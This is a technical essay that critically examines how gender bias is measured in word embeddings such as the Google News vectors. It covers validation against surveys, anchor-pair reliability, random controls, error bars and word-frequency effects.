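Census data can't be used to check the adjective rankings, so Garg and colleagues used people's ratings of 230 adjectives from studies that Williams and Best published in 1977 and 1990. They compared these ratings with historical book embeddings for the 1970s and 1990s and found an $r^2$ of at least 0.095 for both decades, or an $r$ of about 0.31. Adjectives that people had rated as neutral were slightly male in the embeddings. Garg and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the embeddings effectively capture stereotypes about adjectives, and added "although noisily" in the journal version.

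These checks don't test the adjective list from the Google News embedding, because they used different text and mostly different adjectives. Zhang and colleagues did test adjectives in Google News, using the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a 1974 psychological questionnaire. It contains twenty traits that people considered desirable in men, such as "assertive", and twenty that they considered desirable in women, such as "compassionate". After dropping traits without a vector and adding related forms such as "assertiveness", they had 27 male and 31 female words. For comparison, they also scored 26 animal names, in pairs such as "hen" and "rooster", whose meanings include gender.

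For each word, they checked only whether the score had the right sign. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, the statistic behind their comparisons of formulas and spellings, which corrects for lucky guesses:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the proportion of words with the right sign and $p_e$ is the proportion expected by chance. A negative kappa is worse than chance. Half the animal names are female, so guessing would get half of them right, and kappa is $2p_o-1$. A kappa of 0.54 means that 20 of the 26 names have the right sign.

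The results for the cosine difference were:

| Words | she–he | Mean of ten anchor pairs | Lowest and highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bem traits | 0.35 | 0.17 | −0.08 (girl–boy), 0.45 (mother–father) |
| Animal names | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.08 (female–male), 0.54 (five pairs) |

On average, the scores get about six in ten of the traits right, where guessing would get five. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such measures cannot accurately predict either stereotyped or literal gender. That is fair for the average, which includes some poor anchor pairs. With "she" and "he", the pair Bolukbasi and colleagues used for their occupation list, the scores get about two thirds of the traits and 77% of the animal names right. Random guessing would do as well on the 26 animals only about once in 200 attempts.

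Six errors in 26 are still a lot for animal names whose gender is given in the dictionary, although Zhang and colleagues point out that some of the names have a neutral use, since "lion" can refer to the whole species. Other formulas also give poor results. RIPA, which keeps the original vector lengths, has mean kappas of 0.19 for the traits and 0.35 for the animals. The neighbour count has mean kappas of 0.18 and 0.15, and it classifies "bull" as female when the anchors are "woman" and "man".

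### Why do occupations do better?

It is tempting to set the occupation correlations of 0.51 and 0.71 against the kappa of 0.17 and conclude that adjective scores are nearly worthless. But these are different statistics. Kappa looks only at signs, so it suffers if zero is in the wrong place, even when the order of the words is perfect. For two bell-shaped measures, each split at its middle, a correlation of $r$ corresponds to

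$$\kappa=\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$$

This puts the results on roughly the same scale:

| Comparison | Reported result | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations and workforce, Google News, twenty anchor words per gender | $r$ = 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Occupations and crowd ratings, Google News, she–he | Spearman 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Occupations and workforce, Common Crawl GloVe | $r$ = 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Adjectives and survey ratings, historical books | $r$ ≈ 0.31 | 0.20 |
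| Bem traits, Google News, she–he | $\kappa$ = 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Bem traits, Google News, mean of ten pairs | $\kappa$ = 0.17 | 0.17 |

With "she" and "he", the traits match crowd ratings about as well as the occupations do. But the Bem list is easier to match, because it contains only traits that people clearly linked to one gender, while the occupations include many neutral ones. So adjectives probably do match people's judgments less well than occupations, but by a smaller margin than in the raw figures.

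The main reason is probably that occupations differ more by gender than adjectives do. Almost all secretaries are women and almost all carpenters are men, while even strongly stereotyped adjectives apply to many men and many women. If scores consist of a real difference plus noise, and the real difference makes up 49% of the variance, $r$ is 0.70. If the real differences were half as large and the noise stayed the same, $r$ would fall to 0.44 without any change in the embedding or the formula.

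Joseph and Morgan found this pattern in a larger study. They asked 247 people to rate 57 kinds of person, such as "nurse", "judge" and "thug", on seventeen scales that included gender, age, strength and links with medicine or politics. They then compared the average ratings with scores from twelve embeddings. How well the two matched depended more on the scale than on the embedding or formula. The match was better on scales where the average ratings varied more, with a correlation of 0.91 between variation and match. Joseph and Morgan credit *The Geometry of Culture* (2018), which surveyed 398 Americans about the gender, class and race associations of everyday things, with reporting this first.

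For individual words, Joseph and Morgan took pairs that a survey clearly separated and checked how often the embedding put them in the same order. With the best settings for each scale, the orders matched 82.1% of the time for the gender of occupations, as rated in the survey by Bolukbasi and colleagues. They matched 71.4% of the time for another survey, about the personalities of people in various jobs and from various countries. Guessing would give about 50%. At the extremes of the survey scales, the embedding's order almost always matched the survey's.

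They infer that it may be safest to study only the most extreme results from an embedding, but this doesn't quite follow from their evidence. They show that when people place a word at an extreme, the embedding usually ranks it correctly. Someone reading a top-twelve list needs to know whether people would agree with the embedding about the words it places at an extreme. People and the embedding both place "nurse" at an extreme, but "maestro" tops the male end of a list even though nobody would call it a typical male job.

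Another possible explanation, suggested by Zhang and colleagues, is that the Bem traits occur less often near words like "he" and "she". An occupation word nearly always refers to a person, and a pronoun often follows. But "aggressive" and "competitive" can just as easily describe a marketing campaign or a housing market, and those uses don't link the words to either gender.

The comparison data for adjectives are also older and less direct. The Bem traits date from 1974, and beliefs about which traits suit women have probably changed. The inventory also measures which traits are considered *desirable* in each gender, rather than what people think women and men are like or how newspapers describe them. A low kappa could therefore mean that the scores are poor, that the inventory is out of date or that it measures something else. Ratings of the published adjectives by present-day readers would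 be more useful and cheap to collect.

### Random words as a control

A correlation is more convincing if meaningless scores do not produce it too. Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019) checked for this in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*. They trained a separate embedding for each of 99 countries on English tweets from 2018, and in each one measured the average gender association of sets of words on particular themes. They then compared these averages with eighteen statistics on gaps between women and men.

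In countries where words about government leaned more female, women tended to have more political power ($R^2$ = 0.28). The best $R^2$ values for the themed word sets were around 0.3, while four sets of randomly chosen words never exceeded 0.09 for any of the eighteen statistics, so the themes clearly matter. The comparison slightly favors the themed sets, though, because there were nine of them and only four random sets, which gave the themed sets more chances of a high value.

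The random control compares countries rather than occupations, so it doesn't carry over directly to Google News. A ranking would need a control with random *anchor* words. This could replace "she" and "he" with two unrelated words, score the same 66 occupations and test how well the scores predict women's share of each job. By chance alone, $r^2$ would average about 0.015.

A stricter control would use anchors that are meaningful but not gendered, such as "hospital" and "factory". The line between them would probably predict women's share of each occupation quite well, because women and men tend to work in different places. If it did nearly as well as the line between "she" and "he", the correlation of 0.71 would be weaker evidence that the scores measure gender rather than type of work.

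### News text against Google Images

*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) compares gender associations in Google Images with those in the Google News embedding. Crowd workers judged the gender of the faces in the top 100 image results for each of 3,495 words for kinds of people, including occupations and roles such as "neighbour". For the 2,986 words that also had a score in the embedding, the correlation between the two measures was 0.5. The images date from 2020 and the vectors from 2013 or earlier, so some of the disagreement may reflect change over time.

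Guilbeault and colleagues also report that gender associations are stronger in images than in text. This claim is harder to assess because the two scales have different units. For images, −1 means that all the faces are female and 1 means that they are all male. The text scores are differences between cosines, and they ranged only from −0.42 for "chairwoman" to 0.33 for "guy". To make the scales comparable, the researchers rescaled the negative and positive text scores separately, so that "chairwoman" became −1 and "guy" became 1.

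After stretching, a text score of 1 means "as male as the most male word on the list", not "always male". The male side had a shorter range, so it was stretched more. An original score of 0.10 becomes 0.30 on the male side but 0.24 on the female side. The researchers say other ways of rescaling lead to the same conclusions, and the correlation of 0.5 depends much less on the choice of method than the comparison of strength does.

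The same problem affects their comparison with the workforce. For 685 occupations, the average gender score was 0.15 (male) in images, 0.08 in US labour statistics and 0 in Google News, which would make news text less male than the workforce. Garg and colleagues, using the same vectors, found that jobs with equal numbers of women and men score slightly male. Both results can be correct because they use different zero points and units. Neither result shows whether news text overstates or understates men's share of these jobs.

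In an experiment that didn't rely on embeddings, the same study had 423 Americans search Google News or Google Images for occupations, or, in the control group, for unrelated things such as apples. Participants then rated the gender they associated with each occupation. Those who had searched for images gave more strongly gendered ratings than the control group, by 0.06 on the scale from −1 to 1. For those who had searched the news, the difference was 0.001. Reading descriptions of 22 occupations is very little exposure to news, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of reading newspapers for years.

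## How stable the ranking is and how large a score must be

A ranking shouldn't depend much on whether the anchor words are "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man", or on whether a program looks up "surgeon" or "surgeons". If such choices change the scores a lot, the scores have low reliability, and a word's exact place on the list means little. According to *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022), researchers have no agreed standard for how much evidence, or what kind, is needed to trust a bias measure.

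### Changing the anchors and the word forms

Zhang and colleagues scored 320 professions in the Google News embedding with each of the ten anchor pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used, and checked whether the pairs agreed on which way each profession leaned. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two judges, was 0.45 for the cosine difference. Only about a quarter of the professions leaned the same way with all ten pairs. If a coin flip decided the direction for each pair, all ten would agree for about one profession in 512.

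"Surgeon" is one of the words that change sides. Its RIPA score is male with "she" and "he" but female with "woman" and "man".

They also capitalised the anchor words. For 230 of the professions, they compared the word's ordinary form with three others. The table gives the kappas, averaged over the ten pairs in every row except the first.

| What changes | Cosine difference | RIPA | Neighbour count |
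|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor pair (all ten compared) | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Anchor pair capitalised (She–He) | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Profession in the plural (surgeons) | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Profession capitalised (Surgeon) | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Profession in capitals (SURGEON) | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

With "she" and "he", the cosine difference classifies "surgeon" as male and "surgeons" as female. Zhang and colleagues count such disagreements against the measure because they assume that a word's social bias stays much the same when its form changes. This is a little harsh, since part of the disagreement reflects real differences in how writers use the forms. Writers refer back to "surgeons" as "they", so the plural appears near "he" and "she" less often, and the capitalized forms "Baker" and "Carpenter" are often surnames. The disagreement still matters because anyone making a list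 has to pick one form, usually without a strong reason.

Two of the anchor pairs may have lowered the agreement unnecessarily. The pair "gal" and "guy" had a kappa of only 0.03 with "Gal" and "Guy", probably because the capitalised words are also first names. Zhang and colleagues also used "mary" and "john" in lower case. The embedding is case-sensitive, so these are not the vectors for the names. Lower-case "john" can be a typing error or slang for a prostitute's customer.

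The list of professions has the opposite effect, raising the measured agreement. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, print what is very probably the same list of 320, and it includes more than twenty words with a built-in gender, such as "waitress", "housewife", "policeman" and "dad". Any two sensible anchor pairs should agree on most of those words. Agreement on the neutral occupations, which are what the ranking is about, is therefore probably below 0.45.

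### Why the pairs disagree

The difference vectors of the ten pairs have an average cosine of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues call this very high, and for word vectors it is: the cosines between differences of random words average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.09. But a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. If $g_1$ is the direction from one pair and $g_2$ the direction from another, both of length 1, then

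$$g_2 = 0.5\,g_1 + 0.866\,u$$

where $u$ is a direction at right angles to $g_1$. The second score of a word $w$ is therefore

$$w\cdot g_2 = 0.5\,(w\cdot g_1) + 0.866\,(w\cdot u)$$

Half of a word's score on the first pair carries over to its score on the second. The rest of the second score comes from a part of the word's vector that doesn't affect the first score. That part might have to do with informal language for "gal" and "guy", and with family life for "mother" and "father".

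Suppose an occupation scores −0.05 with the first pair, which is slightly male, and 0.04 along $u$. Its second score is −0.025 + 0.035 = 0.01, which is slightly female. An occupation that scores −0.20 would need a large score along $u$, more than 0.115, to become female. So words near the middle of a ranking should change sign easily, while words at the ends should mostly keep their sign, although their scores may change considerably.

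Zhang and colleagues tested the explanation by comparing each of the ten pairs with the other nine, using the cosine between their directions and the similarity of their results for professions. Pairs closer in direction gave more similar results, and the correlation was high for all ten.

For normally distributed scores, kappa can be converted to a correlation, which gives a rough idea of how much the pairs share. If profession vectors were no more likely to point along the shared gender direction than along any other, two pairs whose directions are 60 degrees apart would produce scores with a correlation of 0.5, or a kappa of 0.33. The observed kappa of 0.45 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.65. The professions therefore differ more along the direction the pairs share than they would if their vectors favored no direction.

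This correlation may somewhat understate how well the rankings agree, because kappa also falls when the zero point differs between two pairs. Zhang and colleagues don't report how far the professions moved in rank, but they do report that swapping one pair for another changed a profession's cosine difference by more than 0.053 in 69% of cases. The 0.053 threshold is one standard deviation among all frequent words, but occupations are more spread out. In Chan's figures, "nurse" and "carpenter" are 0.386 apart.

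They conclude that much of the "bias" these measures find is an artifact of the measures. That seems right for "surgeon", but it is less convincing for a word far toward one end of the ranking, where changing the anchor pair is more likely to alter the size of the score than its sign.

### The claim that RIPA is robust

Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed RIPA partly to solve this problem. In their theory, the score depends on how much more likely a word is to occur near one anchor than near the other, and this ratio is the same for any two anchor pairs with the same difference vector. They infer that replacing "man" and "woman" with "king" and "queen" would have a negligible effect on the score.

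Zhang and colleagues made this replacement, and 91 of the 320 professions (28%) changed sides. This doesn't refute the theory, which implies stability only if the difference vectors are roughly equal and the embedding reproduces the counts in the text without error. The theory also doesn't cover CBOW. But the practical claim fails for this embedding, since RIPA was no more stable than the cosine difference across the ten standard pairs (kappa of 0.42 against 0.45).

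Ethayarajh and colleagues show more persuasively what can go wrong with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares two groups of words by their cosine differences. They put "door" in one group and "curtain" in the other. "Door" was more male than "curtain" when the anchors were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". Both results had a p-value of 0 and the maximum effect size of 2.

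Those figures follow from using only one word per group. The effect size is the difference between the two scores divided by their standard deviation. For two numbers $a$ and $b$, the standard deviation is $|a-b|/2$, so the effect size is always 2 or −2. "Dog" and "cat" also got an effect size of 2 with the anchors "womanly" and "manly", although their scores differed by only 0.001. The p-value is equally uninformative because it can only be 0 or 0.5. It is the proportion of ways of dividing the words into groups that score higher than the actual division, and two words can be divided in only two ways.

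The example is contrived, as Ethayarajh and colleagues say, but a researcher might choose "masculine" and "feminine" as anchors in good faith. These words are risky because people often use them to remark on an exception, as in "a masculine woman". Scoring each anchor word with the other anchors would reveal any male anchor that scores as female.

### Errors in the anchor lists

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. The lists define concepts such as "female", "unpleasant" or "domestic work". Seven of the papers had taken lists from earlier research on bias. Some authors didn't explain their choices, some gave contradictory versions of the same list in different places, and for one paper Antoniak and Mimno couldn't find the full list.

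Several lists contain the thing they are supposed to measure. One list for domestic work includes "mom", "mum" and "nanny", so it would come out female in almost any text. A list of words for women consists of stereotyped jobs, including "nurse", "homemaker", "librarians" and "socialite". If these were the anchor words for ranking occupations, "nurse" would lean female because it was one of the anchors. The same list includes "baker" and "tailor", which few people would think of as women's jobs.

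Garg and colleagues used much better anchors, apart from "femen", which is probably a misprint and which Du and colleagues replace with "females". If the original program looked up "femen", the effect would depend on whether the embedding has a vector for it. If it has none, nineteen female anchors would remain, and the ranking would hardly change. If it has a vector for something else, such as the protest group Femen, that vector would count for a twentieth of the average. For a candidate with a cosine of 0.30 with "females" but 0.05 with "femen", the misprint would lower the mean cosine with the female anchors by 0.0125. That is far too little to change the rank of "nurse", but it is several times the gap between "carpenter", "mason" and "mechanic".

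How the words are paired can also matter. Antoniak and Mimno trained embeddings on about 7 million words from the *New York Times* and applied principal component analysis to the ten gender pairs. One component explained far more of the variance than any other with the usual pairs, but no component dominated after they shuffled the words into pairs such as "woman" and "his" or "daughter" and "he". They found similar instabilities in the Google News embedding.

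This happens because subtracting "man" from "woman" leaves mostly gender, while subtracting "his" from "woman" also leaves the difference between a noun and a possessive. Garg and colleagues use averages that don't depend on how the words are paired, which avoids this problem.

Even with the correct pairs, the direction from the *Times* articles wasn't purely about gender. The words closest to its female end were "herself", "ms", "her", "she" and "pregnant", and those closest to its male end were "his", "himself", "syndergaard", "baseball" and "pitching". Noah Syndergaard pitched for the New York Mets, and the articles date from April to June 2016, during the baseball season. The embedding is tiny compared with Google's, so one player could influence it more, but the example shows how sports coverage can affect a scale built entirely from words such as "he" and "father".

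In another test, Antoniak and Mimno took six published lists of female words and measured how close each was to a set of unpleasant words in two collections of book reviews. The results were consistent across lists for romance novels but varied widely for history and biography, so which genre seemed to portray women more negatively depended on the list. The Google News embedding showed similar variation.

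### Training the embedding again

The program that trains a word embedding starts from random numbers and draws random words as false answers, so a second run on the same text gives somewhat different vectors. Google published only one run, so nobody can make this comparison for the Google News embedding.

Du and colleagues checked how stable such rankings are in smaller embeddings. They trained 32 skip-gram and 32 GloVe embeddings, differing only in the random seed, on each of three corpora: a Reddit forum about science, a Reddit forum about history, and a collection of Wikipedia articles. They scored the occupations and adjectives from earlier studies, and much larger vocabularies, using 23 anchor pairs and three formulas (the cosine difference, RIPA and the neighbour count).

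For each anchor pair, they computed an intraclass correlation, which here is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between words rather than from the random numbers. Most values were above 0.6. They call this high reliability, although under the convention they cite, values between 0.5 and 0.75 are only moderate. They also measured how consistently each word scored against the different anchor pairs. In skip-gram embeddings trained on Wikipedia, only one of the 10,000 most frequent English words (0.01%) had a value below 0.5, compared with 0.1% of the full vocabulary. Chance in training is therefore probably a minor problem for common occupations in an embedding as large as Google's.

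Singular anchor pairs such as "boy" and "girl" were more reliable than plural ones such as "boys" and "girls". This is a slight weakness of the lists by Garg and colleagues, in which eight of the twenty words for each gender are plurals.

Du and colleagues report high correlations between the three formulas' scores: 0.92 between the cosine difference and RIPA, 0.90 between the cosine difference and the neighbour count, and 0.84 between RIPA and the neighbour count. The formulas therefore rank words more similarly than the paper's conclusion that they "generally fail to agree with one another" suggests. That conclusion is based on a version of the intraclass correlation that equals the average covariance of the formulas divided by their average variance, so this measure drops if one formula's scores are more spread out than another's. With the spreads that Zhang and colleagues found in Google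 News (0.053, 0.239 and 0.431), three perfectly correlated formulas would reach only 0.56. Du and colleagues don't say whether they first put the scores on a common scale. If they didn't, much of the disagreement comes from differences in units, which don't affect the order of the words.

The result for anchor pairs needs the opposite correction. Du and colleagues found them consistent with each other in most cases, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.7. For $k$ anchor pairs whose scores have an average correlation of $\bar r$ and similar spreads, alpha is

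$$\alpha=\frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}$$

With 23 pairs, alpha reaches 0.7 when the average correlation between pairs is only 0.09. A high alpha therefore means that the average of many pairs is dependable, but individual pairs may still disagree. Using several pairs is still worthwhile, because with the correlation of 0.65 estimated above for Google News, ten pairs would have an alpha of 0.95.

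### Putting error bars on a score

The published lists have no error bars. The best error bars would show how much a score might change with a different sample of news, but calculating them requires the articles. Antoniak and Mimno did this for their own collections by drawing twenty random samples of the documents with replacement, training an embedding on each and reporting how much the results varied. The vectors alone aren't enough, because they don't record how often two words occurred together.

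Anyone with Google's file can resample the anchor words. Sakai, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar–Postwar Transition*, used this method on Japanese books and magazines. They trained one embedding for each year of the twentieth century and measured how female three sets of words were: 85 about the home, 551 about work and 35 about politics. For each year, they randomly drew new lists of the same length from the originals, with replacement, so some words could repeat and others could be left out. They did this 1,000 times, resampling the gender words as well as the three sets, and calculated 95% confidence intervals from the results.

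Sakai and colleagues' intervals are suspiciously narrow, too small by their account to see on the graph. If the 35 politics words varied as much as frequent words do in Google News, with a standard deviation of 0.053, resampling those words alone would give an interval of about ±0.018. The whole change in politics between 1946 and 1998 was only about 0.012. The Japanese scores may vary much less, or the published intervals may be for the mean of the 1,000 results, which would make them about thirty times too narrow. The trend could be real in either case, because the same words recur every year and the differences between them largely cancel out when years are compared.

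Resampling shows how much the result depends on individual words in the chosen list. Its main limit, which Sakai and colleagues acknowledge, is that it can't show what a different but equally reasonable list would have given.

The stability of an occupation ranking can be tested by drawing anchor pairs with replacement, scoring and ranking all the candidates, and repeating this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of a word's scores gives an interval for its score, and the middle 95% of its ranks gives one for its rank. Suppose an occupation scores 0.10 on average over ten pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.08 from pair to pair. Its score interval would run from about 0.05 to 0.15. Many neighbouring words on the list would have overlapping intervals, and their order would mean nothing. Scores based only on "she" and "he" can't have such an interval, because there is only one pair to draw.

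It is better to draw related anchor words together or not at all, because treating "aunt" and "aunts" as separate evidence would make the interval too narrow. If "femen" is read as "females", the twenty female anchor words of Garg and colleagues are the singular and plural of eight nouns plus four forms of "she".

### How large a score would be by chance

The 327 occupations of Bolukbasi and colleagues have an average absolute score of 0.08, which looks substantial by the simplest standard, the average of 0.046 for random vectors. The 0.046 follows from the number of dimensions. The squared numbers in a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so in 300 dimensions each averages 1/300. The cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction behaves like one of the vector's numbers, so its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{300}\approx0.058$. For a bell-shaped distribution around zero, the average absolute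 value is 0.80 times the standard deviation, or 0.046.

But word vectors aren't spread evenly in all directions. Two random words in the Google News embedding have an average cosine of 0.13, where random vectors would average 0, and Zhang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.11 instead of 0.058. Words differ a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Unlike a random direction, the direction from one word to another tends to run where words differ. The gender direction is also a difference between words, so it is fairer to compare it with the directions between randomly chosen pairs of words than with random directions.

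Nobody seems to have published this comparison for the 327 occupations, but a rough estimate is possible. The cosine between the difference vectors of two random word pairs has a standard deviation of 0.09. Two random words have an average cosine of 0.13, so their difference vector has a length of about $\sqrt{2-2\times0.13}\approx1.32$. The difference between two words' scores on a random word-pair direction therefore has a standard deviation of about 1.32 × 0.09 ≈ 0.119. Dividing by $\sqrt2$ gives a standard deviation of 0.084 for the scores of single words.

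| Direction | Standard deviation | Average absolute score | Highest of 327 | Twelfth of 327 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vector | 0.058 | 0.046 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Between two random words | 0.084 | 0.067 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The last two columns show the values expected at either end of a list of 327 scores drawn independently from a bell-shaped distribution. A top twelve made entirely of chance associations could therefore run from 0.24 down to 0.15. A projection of 0.12 would be unremarkable on such a list, even if the word fit a stereotype.

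The 0.08 for occupations is only a fifth above the chance value of 0.067 in the second row. The true margin may be smaller, because 0.067 measures variation around the average word, while 0.08 also includes the words that are gendered by definition and any overall lean of the occupations toward one gender.

Occupations seem to lean more on the gender scale than ordinary words do. The standard deviation of 0.053 among frequent words, divided by 0.883 (the length of "she" minus "he"), gives a projection of about 0.06, or 0.048 as an average absolute value. But gender doesn't clearly distinguish occupations more than the difference between two randomly chosen words does.

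The proper test, which would take a few minutes, is to replace "she" and "he" with several thousand random pairs of words, score the occupations with each pair, and count how many pairs spread the occupations out more than "she" and "he" do. It is best to choose pairs whose words are about as similar to each other as "she" and "he", such as "spring" and "autumn". With "treaty" and "uncle", nearly all occupations would be closer to "uncle" simply because they refer to people. The two words should also be about equally common, because word frequency can distort the result.

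### Why the top words look more extreme than they are

The top scores in a list are also too high on average, even if no individual score is biased. Every score is partly error, and a word is more likely to reach the top if its error happens to raise its score.

Let reliability be the share of the variance in scores that isn't error. If true scores and errors are both bell-shaped, the best estimate of a word's true score is

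$$\text{estimated true score}=\text{reliability}\times\text{observed score}$$

with both scores measured from the average of all candidates. Suppose the reliability is 0.6 and an occupation is 2.5 standard deviations above average. Its true score is then probably around 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 standard deviations. The uncertainty is wide, with 95% of such words between about 0.5 and 2.5. "True" only means the average over all equally good ways of measuring, so a true score can still have nothing to do with stereotypes.

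A reliability of 0.6 is realistic for a list made with one anchor pair, given the correlation of about 0.65 between pairs. If somebody scored 327 occupations twice and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.6, only three or four of the top twelve words in the first set would also be in the top twelve of the second. With a correlation of 0.9, seven or eight would be. These figures assume bell-shaped scores. Any words that score well clear of the rest, as "nurse" seems to, will keep their places more often.

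The correction is most appropriate for words about which nothing else is known. "Nurse" is at or near the female end in every list, so there is little reason to think its position is due to luck. "Aimless" reached the male top ten in one embedding but in none of the nine historical ones, so its score should probably be reduced a lot.

A simple remedy is to choose the words with one set of anchor pairs and report their scores from another. Someone with ten pairs could use five to find the top twelve words and publish the scores from the other five. Those scores would mostly exclude the errors that helped put the words on the list.

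This doesn't remove errors in the word's own vector, because every anchor pair is compared with that same vector. Only a second embedding can do that. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.81 between their Google News scores and scores from an embedding trained on web pages. If the correlation between the scores themselves is also 0.81, an occupation at 2.5 standard deviations in Google News would on average be at about 2.0 in the other embedding.

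## How word frequency and training shift the scores

Averaging over many anchor pairs reduces errors that differ from pair to pair, but not errors that push scores the same way with most pairs. Word frequency seems to cause an error of the second kind, since a common word can score as more male just because it is common. Training also exaggerates some of the associations in a text and shrinks others, so a ranking from the vectors can differ from one based on counts in the same text.

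### The most common words lean male

In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2022), Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues scored the words in the Google News embedding by cosine difference, using eight female and eight male anchor words. Google didn't publish word counts, so they grouped the words by frequency rank. They then calculated an effect size for each group by dividing the average score by the standard deviation.

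The 100 most frequent words lean strongly male, while less frequent words lean slightly female on average. The pattern is stronger in a GloVe embedding trained on Wikipedia and newswire, where roughly the 3,200 most frequent words lean male with large effect sizes and rarer words lean female with medium to large effect sizes.

The 100 most frequent words in Google News are presumably words like "the" and "said", not occupations. So this result doesn't explain why "maestro" or "captain" is on a published list, though a weaker trend might run through the rest of the vocabulary.

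### The lean survives shuffling

Frequent words might really occur in more male contexts. To test this, Valentini and colleagues trained skip-gram and GloVe embeddings on a text they could manipulate, the English Wikipedia of April 2021, which has about 1.7 billion words. They again found that frequent words lean male.

They then shuffled all the words of Wikipedia and trained new embeddings on the shuffled text, repeating this with five different shuffles. Each word still occurs as often as before, but its neighbours are random, so "nurse" has no more connection with "she" than "gravel" has. A sound measure should give every word a score near zero.

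The male lean still grew with word frequency in both skip-gram and GloVe embeddings, with large effect sizes for words that occur more than about 10,000 times. Rare words leaned slightly male in skip-gram and female in GloVe.

A comparison score based on PMI, which uses co-occurrence counts directly, showed no clear trend with frequency in either the original or the shuffled text. It leaned slightly male at all frequencies, even after shuffling, so PMI isn't perfectly neutral either.

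The large effect sizes may reflect small shifts, because an effect size is the shift divided by the standard deviation of the scores. In shuffled text, the scores should vary little from word to word, and averaging five runs reduces that variation further. The experiment therefore shows that the shift is systematic, but not that it is large enough to change an occupation's rank.

It also used skip-gram. Valentini and colleagues say the Google News vectors were trained with skip-gram too, but they were very probably trained with CBOW. The two methods make similar updates, so CBOW probably has the same problem. A shuffling test with CBOW would show whether it does.

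### Why "he" attracts common words

Valentini and colleagues suggest that the cause is the unequal frequency of the anchor words. In their copy of Wikipedia, "he" is more than three times as common as "she". The imbalance is smaller for most other pairs, and two pairs reverse it:

| Anchor pair | Male word | Female word | Male count divided by female count |
|---|---|---|---|
| he, she | 11,815,189 | 3,517,570 | 3.4 |
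| man, woman | 443,881 | 236,954 | 1.9 |
| son, daughter | 541,828 | 294,043 | 1.8 |
| brother, sister | 287,544 | 179,511 | 1.6 |
| boy, girl | 124,326 | 141,616 | 0.9 |
| male, female | 181,471 | 282,159 | 0.6 |

A companion study, *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022), explains how this could affect the scores. It found that two frequent words tend to have a higher cosine than other pairs, even after the text is shuffled. Similarity depended on frequency in all 78 combinations of program and settings tested on shuffled text. Straight-line distance also depended on frequency, so the norm distance that Garg and colleagues used doesn't avoid the problem.

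A simplified model gives an idea of why. In shuffled text, all words have the same contexts on average, so training pulls their vectors towards one common direction. Frequent words get many updates and end up close to it, while rare words keep more random noise. Let $a_w$ be the cosine of word $w$ with the common direction. If the noise in different words is unrelated, then

$$\cos(w,\text{she})-\cos(w,\text{he})\approx a_w\,(a_{\text{she}}-a_{\text{he}})$$

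Suppose $a$ is 0.95 for "he" and 0.92 for "she". A frequent word with $a_w=0.9$ then scores −0.027, while a rare word with $a_w=0.2$ scores only −0.006. Both lean male, the frequent one more so, although neither is associated with men. This matches the skip-gram results but not the female lean of rare words in GloVe, which must have another cause.

In the second study, Valentini and colleagues also changed the frequency of "he" directly, by randomly removing Wikipedia sentences containing it until it occurred only a million, 100,000 or 10,000 times. The count of "she" hardly changed. The remaining sentences with "he" are a random sample of the originals, so they should use the word in much the same way. The researchers then scored 4,384 ordinary words with "she" and "he" as anchors.

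In skip-gram, frequent words scored as more female as "he" became rarer in the training text, while the scores of other words changed little. GloVe scores were much less stable, and when "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess". The skip-gram result is the better guide to the Google News embedding because both were made with word2vec, and it suggests that the problem mostly affects common words.

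### The proof about equal frequency

Ethayarajh and colleagues arrived at a similar warning by algebra. They consider an embedding that reproduces the co-occurrence statistics of its text exactly, and a word $w$ that is neutral, meaning that its inner products with the unscaled vectors $s$ of "she" and $h$ of "he" are the same number $m$. Its cosine difference is

$$\cos(w,s)-\cos(w,h)=\frac{m}{\|w\|}\left(\frac{1}{\|s\|}-\frac{1}{\|h\|}\right)$$

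This is zero only if the two anchor vectors have the same length. (It is also zero if $m$ is zero, a case the proof leaves out.) The proof then uses the link between a vector's squared length and the word's frequency:

$$\|x\|^2=\alpha_1\log p(x)+\alpha_2$$

Here $p(x)$ is the word's share of the text and the two $\alpha$s are constants. The vectors for "she" and "he" therefore have equal lengths only if the two words are equally frequent. Otherwise the cosine difference gives a neutral word a gendered score.

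Ethayarajh and colleagues add that the problem often goes unnoticed with gender because each anchor word has a counterpart that is about equally common, such as "man" and "woman" or "boy" and "girl". In the Wikipedia counts, this is true of "boy" and "girl" but not of "he" and "she", the pair used to produce the famous occupation list.

The shuffled embeddings lean male, but this proof predicts a female lean, so it doesn't explain the shuffling result. If "he" is more common and so has the longer vector, $1/\|h\|$ is the smaller fraction, and a neutral word with a positive $m$ comes out slightly female. For example, if the word's cosine with "she" is 0.20 and the vector of "he" is 5% longer than that of "she", the word's cosine with "he" is 0.19.

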